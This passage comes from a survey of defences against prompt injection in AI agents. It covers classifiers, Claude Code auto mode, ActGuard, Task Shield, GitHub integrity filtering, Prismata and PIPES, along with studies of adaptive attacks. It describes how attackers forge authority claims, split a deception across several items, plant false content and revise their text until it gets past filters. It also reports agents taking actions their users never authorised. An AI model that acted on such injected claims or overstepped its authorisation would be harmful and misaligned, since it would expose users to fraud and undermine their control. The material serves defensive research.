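Some of the successful attacks posed as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter keeps text that seems relevant to the user's instruction, so it can let an on-topic attack through, as a relevance score can.

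### Admitting the text with a warning

In auto mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code can run most commands without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, called a probe, that scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the context window. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request. The agent then reads both the warning and the result.

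When flagged text is passed to the model with a warning, a false positive does little harm. The invoice assistant could still read the supplier's email and see that a new invoice replaces the old one. But a real attack also reaches the model intact, so the defence depends on whether the model acts on the warning. Anthropic doesn't report the probe's detection rate or how often its warnings work.

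Dhouib and colleagues tested spotlighting, a related method that puts markers around every tool result, flagged or not, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. With Qwen on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, and task completion under attack rose from 80.0% to 85.4%. With Gemma, attack success rose from 39.5% to 43.9%, and completion fell from 64.0% to 55.8%. A warning is probably most useful to a model that already distinguishes data from instructions fairly well, but the evidence comes from only two models.

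Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, also screens what it reads. Anthropic reports that classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context window, including images and hidden text. When they flag something, the system intervenes to guide the model's behaviour. The company published these attack success rates in November 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5:

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
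|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did very little, especially for Opus 4.5. Anthropic later improved both the classifiers and the intervention that follows a flag, but the figures don't show which change mattered more.

The test used Anthropic's automated attacker, which combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are per attempt, so they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76%. Successes probably cluster in the weaker environments, which would lower that figure. Anthropic describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

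### Checking the actions that follow

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) admits all text at first and audits each tool call just before it runs. An instruction to pay a stranger, for example, does no damage until the assistant tries to make the payment.

Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools that it expects to need next. Suppose the invoice assistant expects to open another email but then proposes a payment. The surprise alone doesn't block the payment, because the assistant may have learned something that justifies a change of plan. Instead, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the text behind the change. It divides them into passages of 80 to 180 characters, selects the five most similar to the proposed action, and gives each passage s a score:

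Δ(s) = [ ℓ(f | H) − ℓ(f | H∖s) ] − [ ℓ(g | H) − ℓ(g | H∖s) ]

Here f is the tool the agent chose, and g is the most probable of the tools it had expected. H is the user's request plus everything the agent has done and read so far, and H∖s is H with the passage hidden. ℓ is the log-probability of the tool's name, divided by the number of tokens in the name.

For example, hiding a passage might lower ℓ for the payment tool from −0.4 to −1.9 and raise it for the email tool from −1.6 to −0.8. The first bracket is then 1.5, the second is −0.8, and Δ is 2.3. The passage was pushing the agent towards the payment and away from the email. ActGuard sends any passage with a score above zero to a verifier, a language model that decides whether the text is an attack. (A separate Llama 3.1 8B model supplies the probabilities, so the score measures the passage's influence on Llama and only approximates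 its influence on the agent.)

An attacker may also change only the details of a tool call, such as the account number in a payment the user asked for. When the agent uses an expected tool, ActGuard therefore looks for the passages that most resemble the details of the call. Without this step, attack success on the everyday tasks in AgentDyn rose from 3.0% to 24.5%.

The verifier reads the suspect passages and their neighbours together with the user's request and the proposed action, so it has more information than a classifier that sees an email before anyone has acted on it. If it confirms an attack, ActGuard replaces only the hostile passages with a notice, has the agent choose its action again, and audits the new action. It allows two such repairs per action.

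The researchers tested ActGuard on 560 AgentDyn attack cases per agent:

| Agent | Attack success, without and with ActGuard | User tasks completed under attack, without and with ActGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 7.7% → 26.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.4% → 0.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% |

ActGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, and the first two agents completed more of their users' tasks. Task completion fell by ten points for the DeepSeek agent, which was the most resistant to begin with. It also fell by ten points when there were no attacks, so removing hostile text was not the only cause.

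The Gemini results are less reliable. Even without attacks, the Gemini agent completed only 5% of tasks with no defence, but 27% with either ActGuard or Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 has no obvious way to improve an agent's work when nobody is attacking it, so an unrelated fault probably affected the undefended runs.

The choice of verifier affected task completion much more than security. With GPT-5 mini as the verifier, 87.5% of the passages it labeled malicious were real attacks, and the GPT-4o mini agent completed 47.5% of tasks under attack. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the figures were 69.0% and 24.0%. Attack success stayed between 1.6% and 2.5% with all four verifiers the researchers tried.

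ActGuard also takes time. The average task took 106 seconds instead of 54, and the token cost rose by about a quarter. (The paper attributes these costs to the DeepSeek agent, but the success rates printed beside them are those of GPT-4o mini.)

Attacks that told the verifier to declare the text harmless did not succeed more often. Attacks that repeated the same instruction many times didn't either, although the extra audits used up the attempts allowed for some tasks. Wang, Gu and colleagues wrote both kinds by hand, so the results aren't comparable with DataFilter's 83%, which was measured with automatically revised attacks.

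Because ActGuard audits tool calls, it would miss an attack that changes only the assistant's final answer, such as an instruction to report a lower invoice total.

Claude Code's auto mode combines its warnings with a second classifier that judges commands and other risky actions before they run. This classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. File reads and edits within the user's project skip this check. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a bad action.

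In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, a quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviewed only the blocked actions and cut the false-positive rate to 0.4%. Together, the stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. None of these rates measures how often the whole system stops an injection.

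When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system prompts the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to one extra attempt, whereas withholding an email might prevent the agent from completing the task.

### Two findings about auto mode in August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes the evidence Anthropic published with the change. Anthropic had commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code available on 17 July against 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which the firm did not share with Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet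 5 in auto mode.

A separate study compared auto mode with human approval. During a work session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid developers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. This is a strong argument against relying on people to approve every step, but about one in nine of the dangerous commands would still have run under auto mode.

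On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. The agent downloaded files the attacker had prepared, and a later, ordinary-looking command ran malicious code hidden among them. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind the reported success rate of 60% to 80%. The main version worked in three of five runs, and two forms of a variant worked in three and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were too small to establish a general success rate, but they are enough to show that the attack works.

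The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different kinds of attack. The commissioned test measured whether planted instructions could steer the agent. In Rehberger's attack, the model never followed a malicious instruction from a website. Willison added this correction to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) after a reader pointed it out. The harm came from the files themselves, so there may have been no command for the probe to flag. The action classifier doesn't see tool results, and a request to unpack some files and run a short program is normal in software development.

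The commissioned result is also weaker evidence than 720 independent failures would be. Crosley reports that the testers ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times, and repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely, but if only the scenarios count as independent, the true rate could be as high as 4%. Even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can look for a method that the testers left out.

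In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. He recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted network access) that contains no passwords or other credentials. Willison agrees and considers a sandbox the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker's attention.

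## Attacks that a classifier cannot recognise from the text alone

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code may have contained no command for a classifier to flag. Other attacks do contain a request, but it is worded like ordinary business correspondence. A supplier might write to the invoice assistant that the finance director has already approved a payment. The wording would be the same whether the claim was true or fraudulent.

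### Two emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of emails to test such cases. The emails in each pair differ by only one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version adds that company policy already authorises the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, though the user never gave it that authority. The other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version tells the agent to ignore its instructions, and both mention the assistant, so a classifier can't use that word to tell them apart.

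Two of Meta's small classifiers scored all 8,400 emails. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, a little better than guessing (0.5), and Prompt Guard had 0.43, a little worse than guessing.

The experiment was bound to be hard for these classifiers because it removed the wording they rely on. A classifier trained on such pairs could probably learn to detect claims of authority, but it would then also flag true claims, and some companies do let assistants acknowledge contracts.

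The right decision also depends on what the user delegated. The researchers paired each email with one of two requests. In one, the user asks only for a summary of pending legal emails. In the other, the user asks the agent to confirm receipt of finalised contracts. Replying is right only after the second request, whichever clause the email contains. A classifier that reads only the email has to give it the same score under both requests.

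An agent sees the user's request as well as the email, but it may still wrongly decide to reply. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim made little difference, so the model's main fault was treating a request for a summary as permission to reply. A version trained with SecAlign to resist injections did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails with the false claim and 85.1% of the neutral ones.

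### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the context as well as on the information itself. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

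Five parameters describe a flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them from disclosures to any action an agent might take. Suppose an email asks the invoice assistant for the firm's payment schedule and says that the finance director has agreed:

| Parameter | Question about the action | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The supplier, or someone using its name |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever reads mail at the reply address |
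| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The firm and every supplier on the schedule |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A list of planned payments |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority would the agent act? | The director's consent, if it exists |

On this view, an injection gives the agent a false value for one of the parameters. A message forged to look like the user's misstates the sender, and an invented policy misstates the transmission principle. The classifier receives the claim but not the facts needed to check it.

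One message can also contain both authorised and unauthorised requests. In another test, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to take an internal action that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and to send a message to an outside contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A filter that admits or rejects whole emails would not have helped, because rejecting the email would also have blocked the authorised request.

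### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent decides whether to act from what it observes, which includes facts it has verified and claims it has not.
2. For some action, two situations produce exactly the same observation. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has supplied the claims and the action is inappropriate.
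3. An agent that observes the same thing in both situations must act with the same probability in both.

If that probability is p, the agent carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A deterministic agent always makes one of the two errors.

The proof is valid, and it applies whether the probability p comes from a written rule, a large neural network or a coin toss. A more intelligent agent would do no better with the same observation.

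The second premise is the important one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that such pairs of situations exist in every deployment. They also note that a trusted check can remove a pair by changing what the agent observes. They argue for the premise informally, on the grounds that attackers can invent endless contexts while each method of verification covers only some claims. The argument therefore rules out a perfect filter wherever the right decision depends on an unverified claim. It doesn't rule out filters that verify claims, and it doesn't show how often an imperfect filter would be wrong.

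The second premise is true of a classifier that sees only the text. Such a classifier verifies nothing, and the paired emails show that the same text can call for opposite decisions.

A defender doesn't need to verify every story an attacker could invent, only the facts that would justify a harmful action. An attacker can invent endless reasons to pay a supplier through a new account, but the bookkeeper's firm can require a call to the supplier's known phone number before any such payment, whatever the email claims. An honest supplier then waits a day for its money, which is much better than losing it. For nearly harmless actions, such as acknowledging an invoice, the firm can let the assistant act on unverified claims and accept that some are false.

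In the researchers' strongest attack, a language model revised emails over up to 15 rounds, in three separate runs per scenario, to make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Without further revision, the best emails also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Most often, the attacker had forged an earlier message from the user. The agent had no way to check it, and its developer had instructed it not to ask the user before sending. A search of the user's sent mail would probably have exposed many of the forgeries.

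Verification has limits too, because it depends on the person who answers the agent's questions, and few of the developers in the auto mode study refused a dangerous command. Some claims are also hard for anyone at the firm to check in time, such as a warning that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting now. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect fully autonomous agents to face more and more of these cases. That seems likely, but developers can withhold autonomy for actions where a false claim would do serious harm.

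### Attacks split across several items

An attacker can also spread a deception over several items. Suppose the attacker emails the bookkeeper to say that a company called Harlow Services now handles a supplier's billing. A web page lists the supplier among Harlow's clients, and two weeks later Harlow sends an invoice with its own account number. Companies outsource their billing all the time, so each item looks harmless by itself, but together they could redirect a payment.

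A classifier that scores items separately might give these three 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. Taking the highest score or combining them in another way would not help much, because three honest items about outsourced billing would score the same. Lowering the threshold enough to flag even one of these items would block a lot of genuine mail.

The classifier could instead examine items together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A session with 200 items contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per pair, checking every pair would raise about 20 false alarms. Giving the classifier everything the agent has read avoids checking each combination, but the classifier then has to find a few relevant sentences in a very long text. It also needs the text of earlier sessions if the first email arrived last month. Checking the payment is easier,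 because the assistant has to name an account, and the firm can compare that account with its records.

History can help an agent as well as mislead it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents that had permission to handle one kind of request from a colleague and then received one outside that permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorised requests without any history, and 7.0% after seeing the colleague make several legitimate requests. The rate fell less for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%. All the history in this test was honest. The researchers warn that an attacker who shapes the early messages could teach the agent a false idea of what is normal and exploit it later.

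### False content with no instruction

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses its title as the name for attacks that mislead an agent with false or biased information instead of instructions. A ticket seller could tell agents to ignore its competitors, but a classifier might catch that instruction. The seller could also promise to refund 90% of the price three days after purchase, which is an attack only if the seller is lying. An agent looking for cheap tickets would then buy from it without being told to.

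Such text fits the second premise of the impossibility argument, because a supplier's statement that "We changed banks in March" reads the same whether or not it is true.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented scenarios about finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products. In each, an agent doing research for a user had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, at 61.7%. Nearly every model included nearly every fake charity.

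The test then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. This table shows the share of misleading documents that the models still included (the averages in the last three columns follow from the published results for each model):

| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 89% | 39% | 15% | 5% |
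| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

The source warnings worked better than the refutations, because a warning gives the model a reason to discount one claim instead of leaving it with two that conflict. Larger models were not consistently better at using the warnings and refutations. After a refutation, the smallest Llama model included 3.3% of the documents, compared with 20% for the largest.

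These figures show how well a model can use good evidence, not how well it would find any. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings for the test, so they were always available and correct. According to the paper, real fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. They also rely on outside sources, where an attacker may have planted supporting text. Sometimes there is no evidence to find yet, as when a fake charity appears within hours of a disaster. Every document in the test was misleading, so the test doesn't show how many honest documents an agent would discard because of a mistaken warning.

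### What happens when attackers adapt

Even attacks that do contain instructions can become hard to recognise once the attacker has revised the wording. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Seven of the 12 appear in this table. The arrows show the change in attack success on AgentDojo, from a fixed attack to an adaptive automated one:

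| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard classifier | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard classifier | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
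| Google's Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task, and flags a tool result if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The other five defences did no better. DataSentinel, the detector that asks a model to repeat a secret word, failed in every case. Of the training defences, StruQ failed in 100% of cases and MetaSecAlign in 96%. Two defences meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content also failed, RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%.

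Prompt Guard made almost no difference against the adaptive attack. PIGuard helped more, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack with no defence, so the zeros in its column are not evidence that the filters worked.

The adaptive rates are the share of test scenarios in which the attacker found a successful text within 800 attempts, so they are much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. The attackers also saw each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider normally could not see. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted content, because most of the attacks they chose would be certain to fail against such defences. The study therefore shows that these filters fail against a determined and well-informed attacker, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

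Human testers as a group did even better than the automated attack. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated attack attempted, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. However, the group had many independent tries at each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

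Most individual submissions failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind Prompt Guard, 23.8% succeeded, compared with 9.3% on the same task without the filter. The filter probably did not cause the higher rate, because participants varied widely in skill and those who attempted the defended version may have been better or had more practice.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who didn't know which defence was in place and learned only how often each text worked. After six rounds of revision, attack success on GPT-4o mini rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard held success to 4.6%. These rates are well below those of Nasr and colleagues, though the agents also differ. They are probably a better guide to what an outsider with a modest budget could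 achieve.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used a group of agents that shared notes as they searched for attacks, and found that frontier models still follow injections. The injected instructions were harmless, because a model may refuse a dangerous request without recognising that it was injected. The study suggests that more capable models are better at searching for attacks this way, so progress in AI may also help attackers.

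An attacker who gets past a classifier still has to persuade the agent, which the rewritten pages in Ghadamyari and Habibi's test seldom did.

### Showing the classifier the user's task

The paired emails suggest an obvious remedy, which is to give the classifier the user's request along with the text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a defence on this idea. A language model extracts every instruction from each message and scores how much it contributes to each of the user's tasks. If c(e, t) is the contribution of instruction e to task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is

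A(e) = Σ_t c(e, t)

and the system flags the instruction only if A(e) = 0. It then adds an alert and a reminder of the user's tasks to the tool result, and it blocks any tool call that fails the same check.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield cut the standard attack's success rate from 47.7% to 2.1%. It also raised the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The attack still succeeded 6.3% of the time in the banking tasks, compared with at most 1.4% in the other three groups. In banking, users and attackers both tend to ask for payments, so an attacker's request may look more like a contribution to the user's task. The attacks were all fixed in advance, and Jia and colleagues ran each task once.

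Task Shield should work well against off-topic instructions, such as an advertisement hidden in an invoice, which would score 0. An instruction to use a "corrected" total scores above 0, because an accurate summary would have to include any genuine correction. A stricter threshold would not separate false corrections from true ones, and would start to flag legitimate intermediate steps, such as opening an attachment. Nasr and colleagues found that successful attacks commonly present the harmful action as a step that the user's task requires, and Task Shield is designed to allow such steps.

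Later systems draw finer distinctions. *AlignSentinel* (2026) sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit it, and text with no instructions. This avoids flagging "Pay within thirty days" merely because it is an instruction. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a language model a list of rules for flagging text, including requests that go beyond the task or are unrelated to it. Another rule covers changes to the answer's content that take control away from the task. That rule could apply to a false total, but the model would still have to detect that the total was false.

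In Liu's tests, a small classifier that didn't see the user's request detected more injections than models that did. Two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, given the request and used as judges, caught between 54% and 78% of injections on two agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate. Horizon-Labs, the small classifier, was trained on similar tool results and caught 82% and 100% without the request. Giving the request to another small classifier, Sheltron, cut its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%, though its developers had not documented that use.

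Liu also tested injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question, for example by making it write the answer in code. One judge caught only 1% of these injections, compared with 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack involving computer code. The judge's prompt covered only unrequested actions, so a broader prompt might catch more of these injections but also raise more false alarms.

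The user's request helps a classifier least when it is vague. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address, while others leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open ones. PIGuard doesn't see the request, but even a classifier that did would have little to compare an instruction with, because every item on the list is part of the task. If the bookkeeper tells the assistant to deal with whatever the suppliers need, a request to update a supplier's bank details fits the task.

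## Filtering by source and position instead of wording

A filter can judge text by who wrote it or where it appears, which an attacker controls less easily than the wording. An attacker can reword an email to an invoice assistant as often as they like, but they have to break into the finance director's account to send it from there. Similarly, a customer's comment on a web page stays in the comment section whatever it contains.

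### Provenance labels and the Biba rule

A provenance label records who wrote a piece of text and how far the system trusts that source, and it is stored outside the text. Software attaches the label when the text arrives, using evidence the writer can't edit, such as the account that posted a comment or a mail server's check on the sender's address. If a sender writes in an email that they are the finance director, the label doesn't change.

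The system also needs a rule for using the labels. Several recent defences draw on one that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977 to protect data in computer systems from corruption. Every program s and every piece of data d has an integrity level I, and

s may read d only if I(d) ≥ I(s)

s may write to d only if I(d) ≤ I(s)

The rule in short is "no read down, no write up". "No read down" stops a program that makes payments from reading a stranger's web page, and "no write up" stops a program that reads such pages from changing the firm's supplier records.

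Under the strict rule, an assistant that can pay invoices could never open an email from a supplier. A looser version, called low-water-mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted item it has read. After opening the email, the assistant could still summarize it but could no longer make a payment.

### GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub Agentic Workflows use AI agents for routine work in code repositories, such as sorting bug reports. Strangers can post in public repositories, and the GitHub attack that Chang and colleagues classified began with a public issue. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that selects text based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub Next chose this approach because attackers keep rewording their text, so maintainers have to keep adjusting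 any filter based on content.

A gateway checks everything the agent requests from GitHub and assigns it a level. GitHub lists five:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Proposed changes that the project has accepted, and anything in the main branch's history, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Items by the repository's owner, members or collaborators; changes proposed from within the repository; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
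| Unapproved | Items by past or first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including items by people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Items by accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

Each workflow sets a minimum level, and the gateway removes anything below it before the agent's model runs. The agent gets a shorter list of results, and a log records each removal and the reason for it. The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", which hides most strangers' comments. Private repositories have no default minimum.

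Maintainers can override the levels. They can name trusted users, whose items count as approved, or approve a single issue with a label, without trusting its author in general. Another label lowers an issue to "none". An optional setting lets a maintainer approve an item with a thumbs-up or lower it to "none" with a thumbs-down. A refusal overrides an approval, and a block overrides everything.

The level depends on the account that posted the text, and someone else may have written it. If a collaborator pastes a customer's email into an issue, the email counts as approved. A trusted bot that quotes release notes from an outside software package would cause the same problem, and an agent that rewrites text for another agent can lose the label.

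### Prismata and the structure of a page

On GitHub, each comment is a separate item with a named author. An ordinary web page arrives as one document that mixes the site's own buttons with customer reviews and advertisements, often without a reliable record of who wrote which part. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) presents a defence from UC Berkeley that infers each part's source from the page's structure.

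A browser stores a page as a tree of nested elements. The path from the top of the tree to a button usually consists of containers and headings that the site's developers wrote. A customer's review, for example, is on a different branch from the account settings, so it isn't on the path to them.

Prismata makes three decisions about each page before the agent reads it:

1. For each button, link or form field, a language model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only the task, the element's own text and the path above it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.
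2. A second check works down each path from the top and labels elements by who controls them: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It can't see what lies below the element it is labelling. When it reaches a heading such as "Customer reviews", it labels everything underneath as user content without reading it. An element can never get more trust than the one that contains it.
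3. Another model, which sees only the user's task, decides which of these kinds of content the task needs.

Ordinary code then removes the content that the task doesn't need and makes any untrusted content that it does need read-only. It also rejects any attempt by the agent to use a disabled element. If the first two checks give an element e different permissions, the stricter one applies:

permission(e) = min( permission₁(e), permission₂(e) )

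To influence both checks, an attacker has to place text on the path to a useful control, where no heading or similar cue above the text reveals its source.

To measure how often pages offer such a place, Villa and Tan took 5,664 pages, half from Common Crawl and half from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Language models identified 90,408 pieces of untrusted content in them. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) had an element beneath them that an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those (0.1% of the total) had no earlier cue. In all but 15 of the 94, the element was an ordinary link, which can't change anything by itself on a well-built site.

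These figures are shares of all untrusted content, so they don't measure an attack's chance of success. An attacker can search a site for a suitable place and needs only one. The count also relies on language models to recognise both the untrusted content and the cues.

The researchers then tested Prismata against three kinds of malicious pop-up on realistic copies of shopping, forum and other sites. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini.

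| Pop-up | Attack success, without and with Prismata | Tasks completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| Claims that the task is finished | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

When there was no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. Model costs for a set of 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many of its earlier labels.

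An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the pop-up, which *ANGLER* would call engagement, so the share of attacks that did real harm may have been lower. Pop-ups are an easy case for this defence because hardly any task needs one. If the user asks for the best-reviewed product, however, the agent has to be able to read the reviews. Prismata can still keep a hostile review from sending the agent to the password settings, but it can't stop a fake review from changing which product the agent buys.

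### PIPES and what each source may claim

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an attack in which a merchant makes a claim that only the platform has the authority to make. A user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9, but the attacker uses its merchant-written tags to claim that the rating is now 4.9. The tags contain no command, and a check on the agent's actions would not flag the order, because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant and this one appears to be it.

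PIPES, from Nvidia, checks each part of a tool result before the agent reads it. It combines the part's provenance with a prior, an expectation of what the part should contain. For example, tags should describe the food, so a rating in the tags violates the prior. The rating also contradicts the platform's own rating, which comes from a more trusted source. PIPES flags content for either violation, but not for an untrusted source alone, so useful information from a stranger can still get through.

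If a tool always returns the same fields, its developer can specify the expected content and source of each field in advance. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so a language model infers the expected content and source from the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the expected result is a message from GitHub's address that contains a code. For the invoice assistant, a supplier's email could serve as evidence of what the supplier charges, but not of what the finance director has approved.

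The researchers tested PIPES on 195 attacks, removing every item it flagged. The attacker controlled one part of one tool result and could revise it up to ten times, with access to the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdicts. The table gives averages over six groups of tasks (those for the three rival defences follow from the published results for each group):

| Defence | Attack success, Gemma 4 agent | Attack success, GPT-5.6 Luna agent | Task score without attacks, Gemma 4 agent |
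|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 21.6% | 90.6% |
| Language model reviews each action | 21.0% | 14.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 33.7% | 10.7% | 91.2% |
| DRIFT | 11.4% | 7.1% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

DRIFT plans the permitted actions in advance and removes injected instructions. PIPES stopped more attacks than any of the other defenses without lowering the task score. Its advantage was largest on tasks with fixed fields, where it could check each value against a written expectation.

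Ten revisions is far fewer than the 800 attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed. The attacker also used the same model as the PIPES judge, and a more capable model might do better. Unlike Prismata's first check, the PIPES judge has to read the suspect text, so wording could still influence its verdict. Three of the six groups contained only 20 attacks each, so a single success in one of them changes its rate by five percentage points.

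### Strangers, stolen accounts and wrong labels

Useful information often comes from people the system has no reason to trust, as it did in Karunanidhi's memory test. An assistant that hid all email from unknown senders would miss the first invoice from every new supplier.

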